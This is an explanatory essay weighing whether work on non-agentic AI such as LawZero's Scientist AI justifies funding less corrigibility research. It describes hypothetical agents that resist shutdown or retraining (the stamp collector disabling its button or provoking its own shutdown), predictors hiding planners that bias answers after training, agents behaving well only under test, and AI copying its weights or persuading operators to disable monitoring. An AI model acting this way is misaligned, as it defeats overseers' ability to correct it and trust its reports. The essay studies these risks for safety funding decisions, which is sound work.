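# Does work on non-agentic AI justify doing less corrigibility research?

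## What the decision is and what corrigibility means

Corrigibility research studies how to make AI agents accept correction from the people who oversee them, including retraining and shutdown. Research on non-agentic AI tries to make AI safe by building systems that predict and explain but pursue no goals of their own, and so would have no reason to avoid correction. If this work succeeds, corrigibility research may matter less. A funder with a fixed budget has to decide how much, if at all, to cut funding for corrigibility research before anyone knows whether the non-agentic work will succeed.

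Non-agentic AI has far more announced funding than corrigibility research. LawZero (2026), a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its work. Its main design, the Scientist AI, centres on a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and takes no actions. Harms (2026), in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, promised at least US$200,000 in grants and prizes for the year. The first sum is about a thousand times the second, but this ratio overstates the difference between the fields because the government figure is a maximum and AI companies also do corrigibility work that doesn't appear in lists of grants.

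### What "deprioritize" can mean

Deprioritizing corrigibility research can mean spending the next dollar on something else, shrinking the field's share of safety spending, or stopping the work altogether. People conflate these, but an argument for one may not support another.

Whether the next dollar should go to non-agentic designs or corrigibility depends on marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit of money or labour given what others already spend. Returns usually fall as a field grows, because funders take the best projects first. Let N(x) be the benefit of spending x on non-agentic designs and C(y) the benefit of spending y on corrigibility. The next dollar should go to non-agentic designs if N′(x) > C′(y) at today's spending. Ending corrigibility research is justified only if N′(x + y) ≥ C′(0), meaning that after all its funding has moved to non-agentic designs, the last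 dollar moved still does at least as much good there as the first dollar of corrigibility research would. This condition is much harder to meet because, with falling returns, N′(x + y) is smaller than N′(x) and C′(0) is larger than C′(y). Sending the next dollar to non-agentic designs can therefore be the right decision even when ending corrigibility research would be a mistake.

Corrigibility's share of the combined total can also fall without any cut to its funding, as it did in a day with the Canadian and German commitment.

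Harms reported in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (2026) that over 100 applicants had asked for about $2.5 million, and that eight of them received a total of $132,000. On a first reading, Harms thought about three quarters of the applications unpromising, according to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*. Funding the remaining quarter at the average request of some $30,000 would have cost roughly $750,000. So the field could use more money, at least in the judgement of one specialist who wants it to grow. It is less clear how much good the money would do, because many of the grantees are newcomers and Harms concedes a good chance that they will not produce much of importance.

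### Agents, non-agentic AI and corrigibility

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes that its makers set or its training instilled. A coding assistant that edits files, runs the tests and tries again until they pass is an agent. Non-agentic AI answers, predicts or explains without selecting its outputs for their effects on the world. For example, a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain whether or not the forecast will lead anyone to take an umbrella. Systems can be more or less agentic. LawZero treats affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness as separate pillars of agency, so a designer can weaken one and leave the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to limit agency without removing it, such as narrowing a system's knowledge to one domain or shortening the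 horizon over which it can plan.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept, and not to undermine, attempts by its overseers to correct, retrain or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion and set at least four conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
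2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' power to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

These conditions require much more than obeying an off switch. An agent that halts on command still fails them if it lied earlier to keep anyone from giving the command, or if a copy it launched keeps running. Definitions of corrigibility vary, and Nayebi (2026), for instance, uses a different list from the same paper, which sets out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button.

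The shutdown problem is narrower. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of 2024, from which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, starts, the task is to design agents that:

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. try neither to prevent that press nor to bring it about;
3. otherwise pursue their goals competently.

The competence requirement rules out trivial solutions, since a machine that does nothing meets the other two requirements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists nearly the same three. Thorstad loosens them by requiring compliance only in specified circumstances and by dropping the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Anyone weighing a claim of progress should check which problem the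 researchers have solved. A full solution to Thornley's problem would not make an agent repair its own broken safeguards, or stop it deceiving people about matters unrelated to the shutdown button.

### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent can have a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. LessWrong's reference page *Corrigibility* uses the example of an agent that collects stamps. Suppose it expects to collect 1,000 stamps if it finishes its task and none if its overseers press its shutdown button first, and there is a one-half chance that they will. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 500 stamps on average. If disabling the button reduces its total by 10 stamps, it can expect 990 by doing so. An agent that picks the action with the most expected stamps will therefore disable the button. It also has a reason to resist being retrained to collect bottle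 caps, because it would then gather fewer stamps, which is a worse outcome under its present goal.

One natural fix is to give the agent a reward worth u stamps for shutting down. Leaving the button alone is then worth 500 + u/2, which is more than 990 only if u is above 980. But the agent may also be able to provoke its overseers into pressing the button for certain, which is worth u. That is more than 500 + u/2 once u passes 1,000. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that the agent has an incentive to block the button if the reward is too small, and to get someone to press it if the reward is too large, if necessary by doing harm on purpose. This is why Thornley's formulation forbids both. In the toy case, a reward equal to what the agent would have earned anyway removes both incentives. However, Soares and colleagues knew of no scheme that met all their requirements, and later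 theorists have proved limits on what such schemes can do.

The stamp collector has a single goal, but real systems may have several. Thorstad argues that if an agent's goals include respecting people's wishes, staying on may serve one goal and conflict with another. Whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on what its goals are and how it weighs them. Arguments about catastrophe need further assumptions, because an existential catastrophe would itself defeat many goals. This is a sound objection to treating resistance as certain. It weakens the case for research less, since much of corrigibility research aims to ensure that an agent's goals, on balance, reliably favour correction.

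### A disposition and a switch

A shutdown mechanism is equipment or code outside the model that can stop it, whatever the model is disposed to do. Examples are a power cut-off and a program that kills the model's process. Corrigibility is a property of the agent itself. Soares and colleagues grant that a shutdown switch is enough for simple programs. It becomes less reliable when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the way to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it or building a successor without one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four 2015 authors worked, warned in a research proposal, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, that a highly advanced system may be hard to shut down unless it cooperates.

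The 2015 paper also treats restraints alone as inadequate. It compares relying on them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when the sensible fix is to redesign the toaster. Harms finds that many grant applicants make this mistake, taking corrigibility to mean control so tight that the agent has no choice, or a single behaviour such as stopping when told.

Spending on better switches and stronger isolation is not spending on corrigibility research, although it may well be good value. Switches and isolation will also remain useful if non-agentic AI succeeds, because operators will want to withdraw a faulty predictor too.

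### The tool AI exchange of 2012

The dispute over priorities is older than the term "corrigibility". In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the institute, which later became MIRI, to donors. The institute was working on "Friendliness theory", the attempt to specify goals that would make a vastly powerful agent safe. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, a tool, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent would make the same calculation and then execute the result. Since programmers can usually separate calculating from executing, Karnofsky thought that even very general AI should run as a tool by default. Such a tool might help so much with the safety problem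 that it would make earlier Friendliness theory "moot".

Karnofsky addressed the objection that someone would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of rivals. He argued that a programmer that reckless would not slow down to apply safety theory, so the remedy is security that stops reckless launches. This argument is still a problem for corrigibility research, because it accepts that people will build agents but holds that they won't use the research. But it assumes that the builders are outliers. Bengio and colleagues describe leading AI companies whose main business is building agents, and such companies have commercial reasons to want a product that accepts correction.

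Karnofsky's view on funding was more moderate than the argument might suggest. He found the case for the institute having some funding stronger than the case for it having as much as it did, which falls well short of wanting the work to end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, denied that a turn to tools would waste its work. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he argued that a planning tool would need a model of the world, a way of locating the user in that model, and a rule for choosing what to tell the user, and that much the same specialists would have to get these right. Choosing what to tell people can also do harm, because a program that picks explanations by their predicted effect on the user's beliefs is already selecting outputs for their effects. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of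 a disease and the program replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies, which meets the request by ending the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky added that most software does not advise anybody. For example, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. Commenters under a repost of the objection, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, made the related point that people would turn to agents for their speed and capability, whatever the merits of tools.

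The claim of overlap is strongest for the tool Karnofsky described, which searched for the action that maximised something and then had to explain that action. It is weaker for a model that only returns probabilities, provided that nothing in its training rewards it for the effects of its answers. LawZero published a formal safety case for such a model in July 2026, announcing it as *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

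### The two arguments

The case for deprioritizing corrigibility research draws mostly on Bengio and colleagues, though a funder has to supply the comparison of returns:

1. AI systems resist correction because they pursue goals in the world.
2. Developers can build highly capable AI that has no such goals and does not acquire them as it improves.
3. That AI can deliver much of what people want from agents, and can make the remaining agents safe by checking their actions.
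4. Enough developers will use it.
5. A dollar spent on it reduces risk more than a dollar spent on corrigibility.
6. Therefore money should move from corrigibility research to non-agentic designs.

The opposing case owes most to Harms and to Soares and colleagues:

1. Developers will build capable agents whether or not non-agentic designs work.
2. Putting a goal-free model inside a system that acts brings back part of the correction problem.
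3. A capable agent has reasons to resist correction unless someone designs them away, and outside mechanisms may not hold it.
4. Research can make agents more corrigible in time to affect the ones that companies deploy.
5. Very few people work on this, so extra money goes far.
6. Therefore corrigibility research should keep its funding or gain more.

Much of the first list is compatible with much of the second. One can believe both that a goal-free system would never resist correction and that companies will keep selling agents. Bengio and colleagues half expect companies to do so, since they offer the Scientist AI partly as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action would cause and blocks the action if that estimate exceeds a threshold. The two lists conflict over whether such checks leave enough danger to justify separate corrigibility research, and whether that research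 can succeed. Harms is optimistic that it can, arguing that corrigibility is a simpler target than the whole of morality and that an imperfectly corrigible agent might help its overseers find its flaws. Harms also admits that obedient AI concentrates power in whoever commands it.

A funder therefore has to judge, in this order:

1. how much of the correction problem disappears when a system has no goals;
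2. whether developers will build agents anyway, and whether anyone will use the non-agentic designs;
3. how much of the problem returns when a predictor becomes part of a system that acts;
4. whether corrigibility research can succeed, given the theory and then the experiments and incidents;
5. how to turn those answers into a division of money and people.

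## How much of the correction problem a goal-free predictor removes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that developers could build a capable AI system without goals. It concerns the Predictor, the model at the centre of LawZero's Scientist AI. The Predictor might return a probability of 0.05 when asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*.

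In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio says that current chatbots pick up unintended goals in two ways. They first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and so pick up the patterns of that pursuit. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Human raters often reward an answer for agreeing with them, so the model learns to flatter. The Scientist AI's designers try to prevent imitation by changing the data, and reward-seeking by changing what training measures.

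### Facts and records of who said what

A process called contextualization turns every item of data into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proved results become facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. An essay claiming that the Earth is flat therefore enters the dataset only as a record that its author made that claim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, point out that if such essays flooded the internet, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would only learn more about the people who make it.

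The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor has to estimate because the data do not show it directly. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes statements that could account for each record. If a record shows someone asserting X, one of those statements must be "X is true". A single fact can explain thousands of records by different people in different languages, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explaining what people say over copying it. A user who writes a query about X in the format reserved for facts should then get an estimate of whether X is true, whereas a chatbot might give what a person would say about X.

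### Training toward a posterior

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement should have after initial probabilities (the prior) are updated on all the data. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and a source would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Once the source makes the claim, the claim's posterior probability is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The Predictor has to approximate this kind of calculation for a vast number of connected statements, starting from a prior that favours simple causal models of the world.

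The Predictor's target is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where y is the statement, x the context, P_0 the prior and D_n a fixed dataset of n records. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor matches P_n on every query. Nobody can compute P_n exactly at this scale. For hard questions, the Explainer proposes several sets of intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the system averages the answers that follow from them.

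Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because the prior and the data determine its answers, regardless of the effects those answers would have. Honest answers in this sense can still be wrong, for instance when the data are thin or misleading.

### Consequence invariance

An accurate predictor can still have goals, because a forecaster with influence can make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this by requiring that training never reward a model for the downstream effects of its outputs. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including the release of its own answers. But they may not use what happened after a release to adjust the model or to choose between saved versions of it. Those observations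 can only enter the dataset for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. Simplifying slightly, the chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy doesn't favor any of them. A Predictor could therefore move the marker toward position 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a right step whenever the marker is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

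Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance as a symmetry. If the prior does not distinguish between two possible futures, the Predictor must treat them alike. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so the forecasts of a right step at positions 3 and −3 must add up to 100%. The Predictor that steers toward 10 forecasts 75% at both positions, a total of 150%, so it fails. But one that steers toward 0 forecasts 25% at position 3 and 75% at −3, and passes. The symmetry therefore rules out only some steering. How much it rules out in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world contains, which they do not analyse.

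A trained Predictor may break the symmetry through lopsided errors. The formal requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must not favour either of two Predictors that differ only by such a swap of futures. Bengio and colleagues believe developers can write an objective with this property, but concede it would be hard to verify from a model's answers.

Training also has to cover forecasts that affect the events they predict. The solution is to ask hypothetical questions, such as how likely Y would be if the released answer were q, and to prevent any signal from the imagined outcome from influencing the choice of q. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues called getting accurate answers to these questions an open problem. The July paper requires such answers and suggests practising on toy cases in which forecasts influence events.

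### The guardrail

The scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the Predictor, controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm with and without the release. If the release would raise that probability by at least a threshold amount, the scaffold returns "no prediction". In LawZero's worked example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing that 55% figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

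Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in the log-odds of the harm, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A rise from a 1% chance without the release to 30% with it would multiply the odds by about 42 and add about 3.75 to the log-odds. A rise from 0.001% to 0.042% would add almost the same amount. The measure therefore reflects proportional increases in the risk of very unlikely catastrophes, which would be hard to see in a comparison of percentages.

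The guardrail does respond to consequences, but people choose the harm and the threshold, and an auditor can read the rule in the code. The rule also depends on withholding an answer being safe. Where withholding could itself cause harm, as with an urgent medical question, operators would need a different fallback.

### The safety bound

Training could still produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the way that lets a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. They prove that at every step of training

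chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The definitions of the two terms group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

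The bound holds because the dangerous share in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

Nobody can compute either number directly, so the theorem's value depends on the arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

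This figure is meant as an illustration, and it is tiny because it assumes that errors are independent, which the theorem does not. A single flaw, such as a blind spot for slowly growing emotional dependence, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in a thousand had the flaw in some band, R_shell would be at least one in a thousand. An appendix to the paper allows for this possibility, since the rarity argument is weaker if harmful errors are of a kind that barely affects the training loss.

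The argument for a small C_bad depends on consequence invariance. If training carries no signal about downstream effects, it can favour dangerous Predictors only through some other property that happens to correlate with danger. This is a good reason to expect a smaller C_bad than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't let us estimate how small.

Experiments could refute the claim more easily than confirm it. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many dangerous ones would count against a low R_shell, but finding none would prove little. R_shell is also defined over untrained networks, and untrained networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one are far too rare to find by random sampling.

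Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As training computation grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so in the limit it is as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. Developers always stop training short of that limit. The safety case also requires the posterior to be safe in long-run use, and the guardrail's rule does not guarantee this, because many releases could each fall below the threshold and still add up to a large risk.

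### What the argument assumes, and what nobody has built

The argument that the Predictor is accurate assumes that some causal model expressible in language, mathematics or code describes the world correctly, and that the data are informative enough to find it. It also assumes that the Predictor's estimates converge to the posterior for the queries people ask. The prior and the dataset must be neutral, so the argument does not cover cases where someone deliberately biases either one.

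The least secure assumption is that statements in the factual format will keep their meaning on subjects where the Predictor has few examples of them. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all text consists of communication acts, so the training data would seldom include a fact about politics or friendship written as a fact. The Predictor would have to generalize the format from other subjects. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an experimental question and propose checking, for instance, whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

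They leave several dangers out of the argument:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation;
- deliberate misuse by people;
- hostile queries designed to trick the system;
- interactions between several Predictors;
- agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.

Bengio described the same limit in an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, where he spoke of a guarantee against harm that an AI would do of its own accord. Designers must also define harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. Their definition can be weaker because they use it only for the guardrail, and no training process optimizes against it.

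Much of the system is still a specification. The paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. For consequence invariance, it offers one possible construction, training explanations of the past separately from forecasts of the future, but this has not been shown to satisfy the paper's formal definition. The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be cheaper and could show whether the method helps, but it would start from weights already shaped by imitation. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Funders who decide before then will have a theoretical case for goal-free capability but no demonstration of it at scale.

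### Can a predictor have goals after all?

The difference between predicting and acting can look very small. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and an ordinary classifier as free of goals. But a classifier that rates chess moves by quality can be combined with a short program that plays the highest-rated move. The combination is a chess player, although nothing inside the classifier has changed.

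The classifier differs from an agent in how its outputs depend on their use. If someone rewrites the program to play the lowest-rated move, the ratings stay the same and the program loses. An agent trying to win would change its ratings once it learned how people were using them. Correction fails when a system's outputs adapt to get around it, and the classifier's outputs do not adapt. This argument is convincing for the classifier alone, but it does not extend to the classifier and program together, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing the Predictor may be agentic.

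*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related worry that someone might ask how to cure cancer and get a list of steps that includes building an agent. The Predictor itself only assigns probabilities to statements it is given. But a scaffold that searched for the plan most likely to work could find a dangerous one, and safety would then depend on the guardrail recognising the danger.

A deeper objection is that goals could arise inside the Predictor even if nobody rewards them. Forecasting what a rival company will do may require something like planning, and a model that contains a general planner might use it for purposes other than prediction. It could answer accurately throughout training and bias its answers later, when that would serve its goals. Training on a fixed dataset would not catch this, because its answers on that dataset would be right.

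A plausible reply is that training would stop a hidden planner from becoming skilled. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its error, so a skilled planner would have to develop from clumsier ones. A clumsy planner would sometimes think training was over when it wasn't, and bias an answer. That would raise its error, and with no reward for influence to offset the increase, training would weaken the planner. The reply is less persuasive if planning ability develops first and the hidden aim appears only when the model is already good at telling training from use. Nobody has settled which would happen in a very capable predictor.

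Bengio and colleagues fall back on the argument that harmful errors, whatever their cause, must form a coordinated pattern, and that few Predictors in any loss band have one. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, similarly argues that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. This rarity is weak evidence, though, because every useful trained network is also rare among random networks. It matters more whether gradient descent reaches Predictors with hidden planners more easily than equally accurate ones without them. If general planning is the easiest way to forecast well in hard subjects, C_bad could be very large even though training never rewarded predictions for their consequences.

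With the same amount of computation, training without feedback from outcomes probably produces less agency than reinforcement learning. But if developers needed far more computation to reach the same level of ability this way, some of the agency might come back. Bengio argued in the interview with Wiblin that the approach need not take more computation than current methods, which would remove this concern if that holds at full scale.

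Even a Predictor without goals might encode knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". It matters for correction because overseers would rely partly on the Predictor's answers to find its faults. The Explainer is supposed to help by putting intermediate claims into words. The Predictor's probabilities for those claims feed into the final answer, so an explanation that did not support its conclusion would raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge that cannot be put into words could stay hidden.

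Bengio holds that the system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. If withheld knowledge shows up as uncertainty, a cautious guardrail can refuse to answer, which reduces usefulness more than safety. A confident error about harm is harder to handle. The convergence argument implies that such errors are rare across the queries people typically ask, but it allows exceptions.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also includes the objection that a system cannot learn causes from correlations without acting on the world, and that the Predictor will therefore fall behind agents that run experiments. The Predictor would not seek out experiments. When two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain. But its dataset can include the results of millions of experiments that people have already run, and people can run more. The objection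 is a reason to doubt that the Predictor will match agents in research, but it gives little reason to think that the Predictor would resist correction.

### The four conditions of corrigibility

If LawZero succeeds and the Predictor works as described, most research on giving an agent the right attitude to its overseers would be unnecessary for that one system. Research on noticing and fixing faults would still be needed, as is clear from the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent.

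**Tolerating alteration and shutdown.** The Predictor would meet this condition without further work because, unlike the stamp collector, it has no goal that shutdown would thwart, and it keeps no memory between queries that could carry a plan forward. Overseers would still need a working off switch and the authority to use it. Bengio and colleagues include loss of oversight among the harms a guardrail could check for, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server or persuading operators to disable monitoring.

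A working Predictor would have no motive to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It could still mislead people by being wrong, and a hospital that acted on a bad estimate would suffer the same harm whether or not the error was deliberate. Overseers would have to keep comparing its estimates with actual outcomes, which is slow for long-range forecasts and impossible for some questions. Someone must also write the rule for choosing between forecasts when several would come true if released. A badly chosen rule could steer an audience even though the Predictor has no goal of doing so.

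The Predictor would not repair safety measures or report that they had broken. It could estimate the probability that the guardrail had failed, but only if somebody asked. LawZero acknowledges that its training will not make the Predictor care about moral principles, even when it can predict violations of them. The scaffold's programmers would therefore have to write routine checks and alarms, which is ordinary engineering and probably easier than training an agent to look after its own safeguards.

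A corrigible system must preserve its programmers' power to correct it when it modifies itself or creates new systems. The Predictor does neither, so this condition doesn't apply to it. But its developers will replace it, and each replacement will need a new safety case because the bound covers only one training run.

Replacement also raises a difficulty specific to this design. If developers release one version, see bad results and switch to another because it did better in use, they have selected a model for its consequences, which consequence invariance forbids within a training run. A few such choices would put little pressure on the system to steer events, but thousands of automated ones might put a lot. Developers would therefore need ways to learn from failures and retrain without favouring Predictors whose answers happened to lead to good outcomes. Corrigibility research on agents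 is mostly about other problems, so work on this one should be funded from the budget for non-agentic designs.

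## Whether agents will be built anyway and whether non-agentic designs will be used

A Predictor that worked as LawZero intends would need little corrigibility research for itself. Whether it would reduce the need for that research elsewhere depends on how likely companies are to deploy capable agents and how likely anyone is to use non-agentic designs. Both could happen, since LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' agents and would sell well only if many such agents were deployed.

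### Why acting systems beat advisers

The writer Gwern made the best-known case for expecting agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Responding to proposals like Karnofsky's to confine AI to giving advice, Gwern argued that agents would be worth more to users and would also become more intelligent.

The economic argument starts with the time a person needs to approve each action. Suppose approval takes up a fraction h of the time a job takes, and a machine speeds up the rest by a factor s. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of 1/(h + (1 − h)/s), which cannot exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, the algorithm cannot run more than twice as fast as it does now.

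Keeping a person involved causes a larger relative delay as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including five minutes for a person to check the result. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 14.5 minutes, and the check is about a third of that. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about six minutes, and the check takes five of them. A competitor who skips the check would then finish in about one minute.

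The check may also stop being useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people who were not grandmasters won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people contributed mainly by preparing openings. People who rely on a machine's advice also lose the skill they would need to correct it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

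Gwern adds that people mostly want results. For example, an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which stock to buy. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist and users to choose agents unless they are considerably worse.

This argument is strong against requiring human approval of every action, but much weaker against automatic checks, because a guardrail that answers in a fraction of a second does not bring back the human delay. Gwern's reasons for expecting agents are therefore compatible with wide use of non-agentic AI, as long as it is a component of agentic systems and not a substitute for them.

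### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can. An agent that finds no useful action can still answer questions, so it should do at least as well as the tool, and better when actions help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a time horizon long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses.

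Choosing what to observe can make learning much more efficient. For example, researchers who examine a clinical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. Experimenters who measure the least certain cases more, instead of measuring all cases equally, can sometimes reduce the variance of their estimates by half or more.

However, many of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A network can attend to one part of its input more than another, spend more computation on a hard question, or adjust how fast it learns. None of this requires selecting outputs for their effects on the world, so a predictor could do it too. Gwern's argument does count against non-agentic AI when it comes to experiments in the outside world. Bengio replies, in the interview with Wiblin for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that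 a good predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and someone can then run the most informative one. He accepts that a system that picks experiments for itself has become agentic, and would put a guardrail on it.

The recent history of language models supports the economic argument better than the learning one. Models got most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text. Wiblin recalled that only a year or two earlier, models that knew an enormous amount could barely navigate a web page, and that they needed a lot of extra training to act usefully. If acting were the best route to intelligence, we would expect models to have become competent at it sooner. But companies paid for the extra training, as the economic argument predicts.

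### Agents in 2026

Companies already build and sell AI agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the world is demanding and building agents with goals. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said the leading companies' combined spending on computing facilities and training was hundreds of billions of dollars. MIRI researchers disagree with Bengio about much else, but *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their book, also attributes the companies' push toward agents to user demand, as well as to business sense.

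The tasks that agents can complete have also grown longer, so approving every step takes people more time. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that a leading model could complete half of the software tasks that take skilled people about 50 minutes. This length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach nearly seven hours by December 2026. The tests used well-specified software tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how agents perform in a messy office, but a great deal of the money is in software.

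LawZero's plans may be the strongest evidence that agents will be built anyway. It is the best-funded organisation working on non-agentic AI, and it also intends to build an agent, although a safer one. Bengio described an agentic version of the Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail, and said that his earlier presentations had overemphasised the non-agentic part. It is hard to find anyone influential in this debate who plans for a world without agents.

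Agents face some resistance from customers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and that a recent industry paper attributes the problem to the rapid spread of agents. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, head of AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that the trust gap is widening, and compared AI unfavourably with bridges, which have engineers and inspectors behind them. If insurers refuse cover, some hospitals and banks will keep people in charge of decisions for longer. But this would also give companies a reason to pay for safer agents, so it could raise demand for guardrails and corrigibility as easily as it reduces demand for agents.

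For a funder, the uncertain part of the forecast is how capable agents will become. Corrigibility research matters most for agents capable enough to work around an external off switch, which are also the agents that proposed restrictions target.

### Proposals to restrict agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They are concerned about systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If such an agent maximises a reward that people can withhold, it has an incentive to remove those people from the process. Testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, because an agent capable enough to do this may also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. They conclude that regulators should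 not rely on testing to decide which of these agents are safe, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute (a LawZero donor), instead sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Under his proposal, developers could still build powerful "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a general question-answering system need not act autonomously. Aguirre would enforce this by limiting the computation used to train and run models and by imposing heavier legal liability on systems that combine all three properties.

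Both proposals would leave many agents legal. A coding assistant that works for an afternoon is probably not a long-term planner in Cohen and colleagues' sense, and a narrow agent would pass Aguirre's test. If governments adopted either proposal in full, companies would still sell ordinary agents, but the most dangerous ones would be built later or not at all. This would make corrigibility research less valuable, but it would still be useful.

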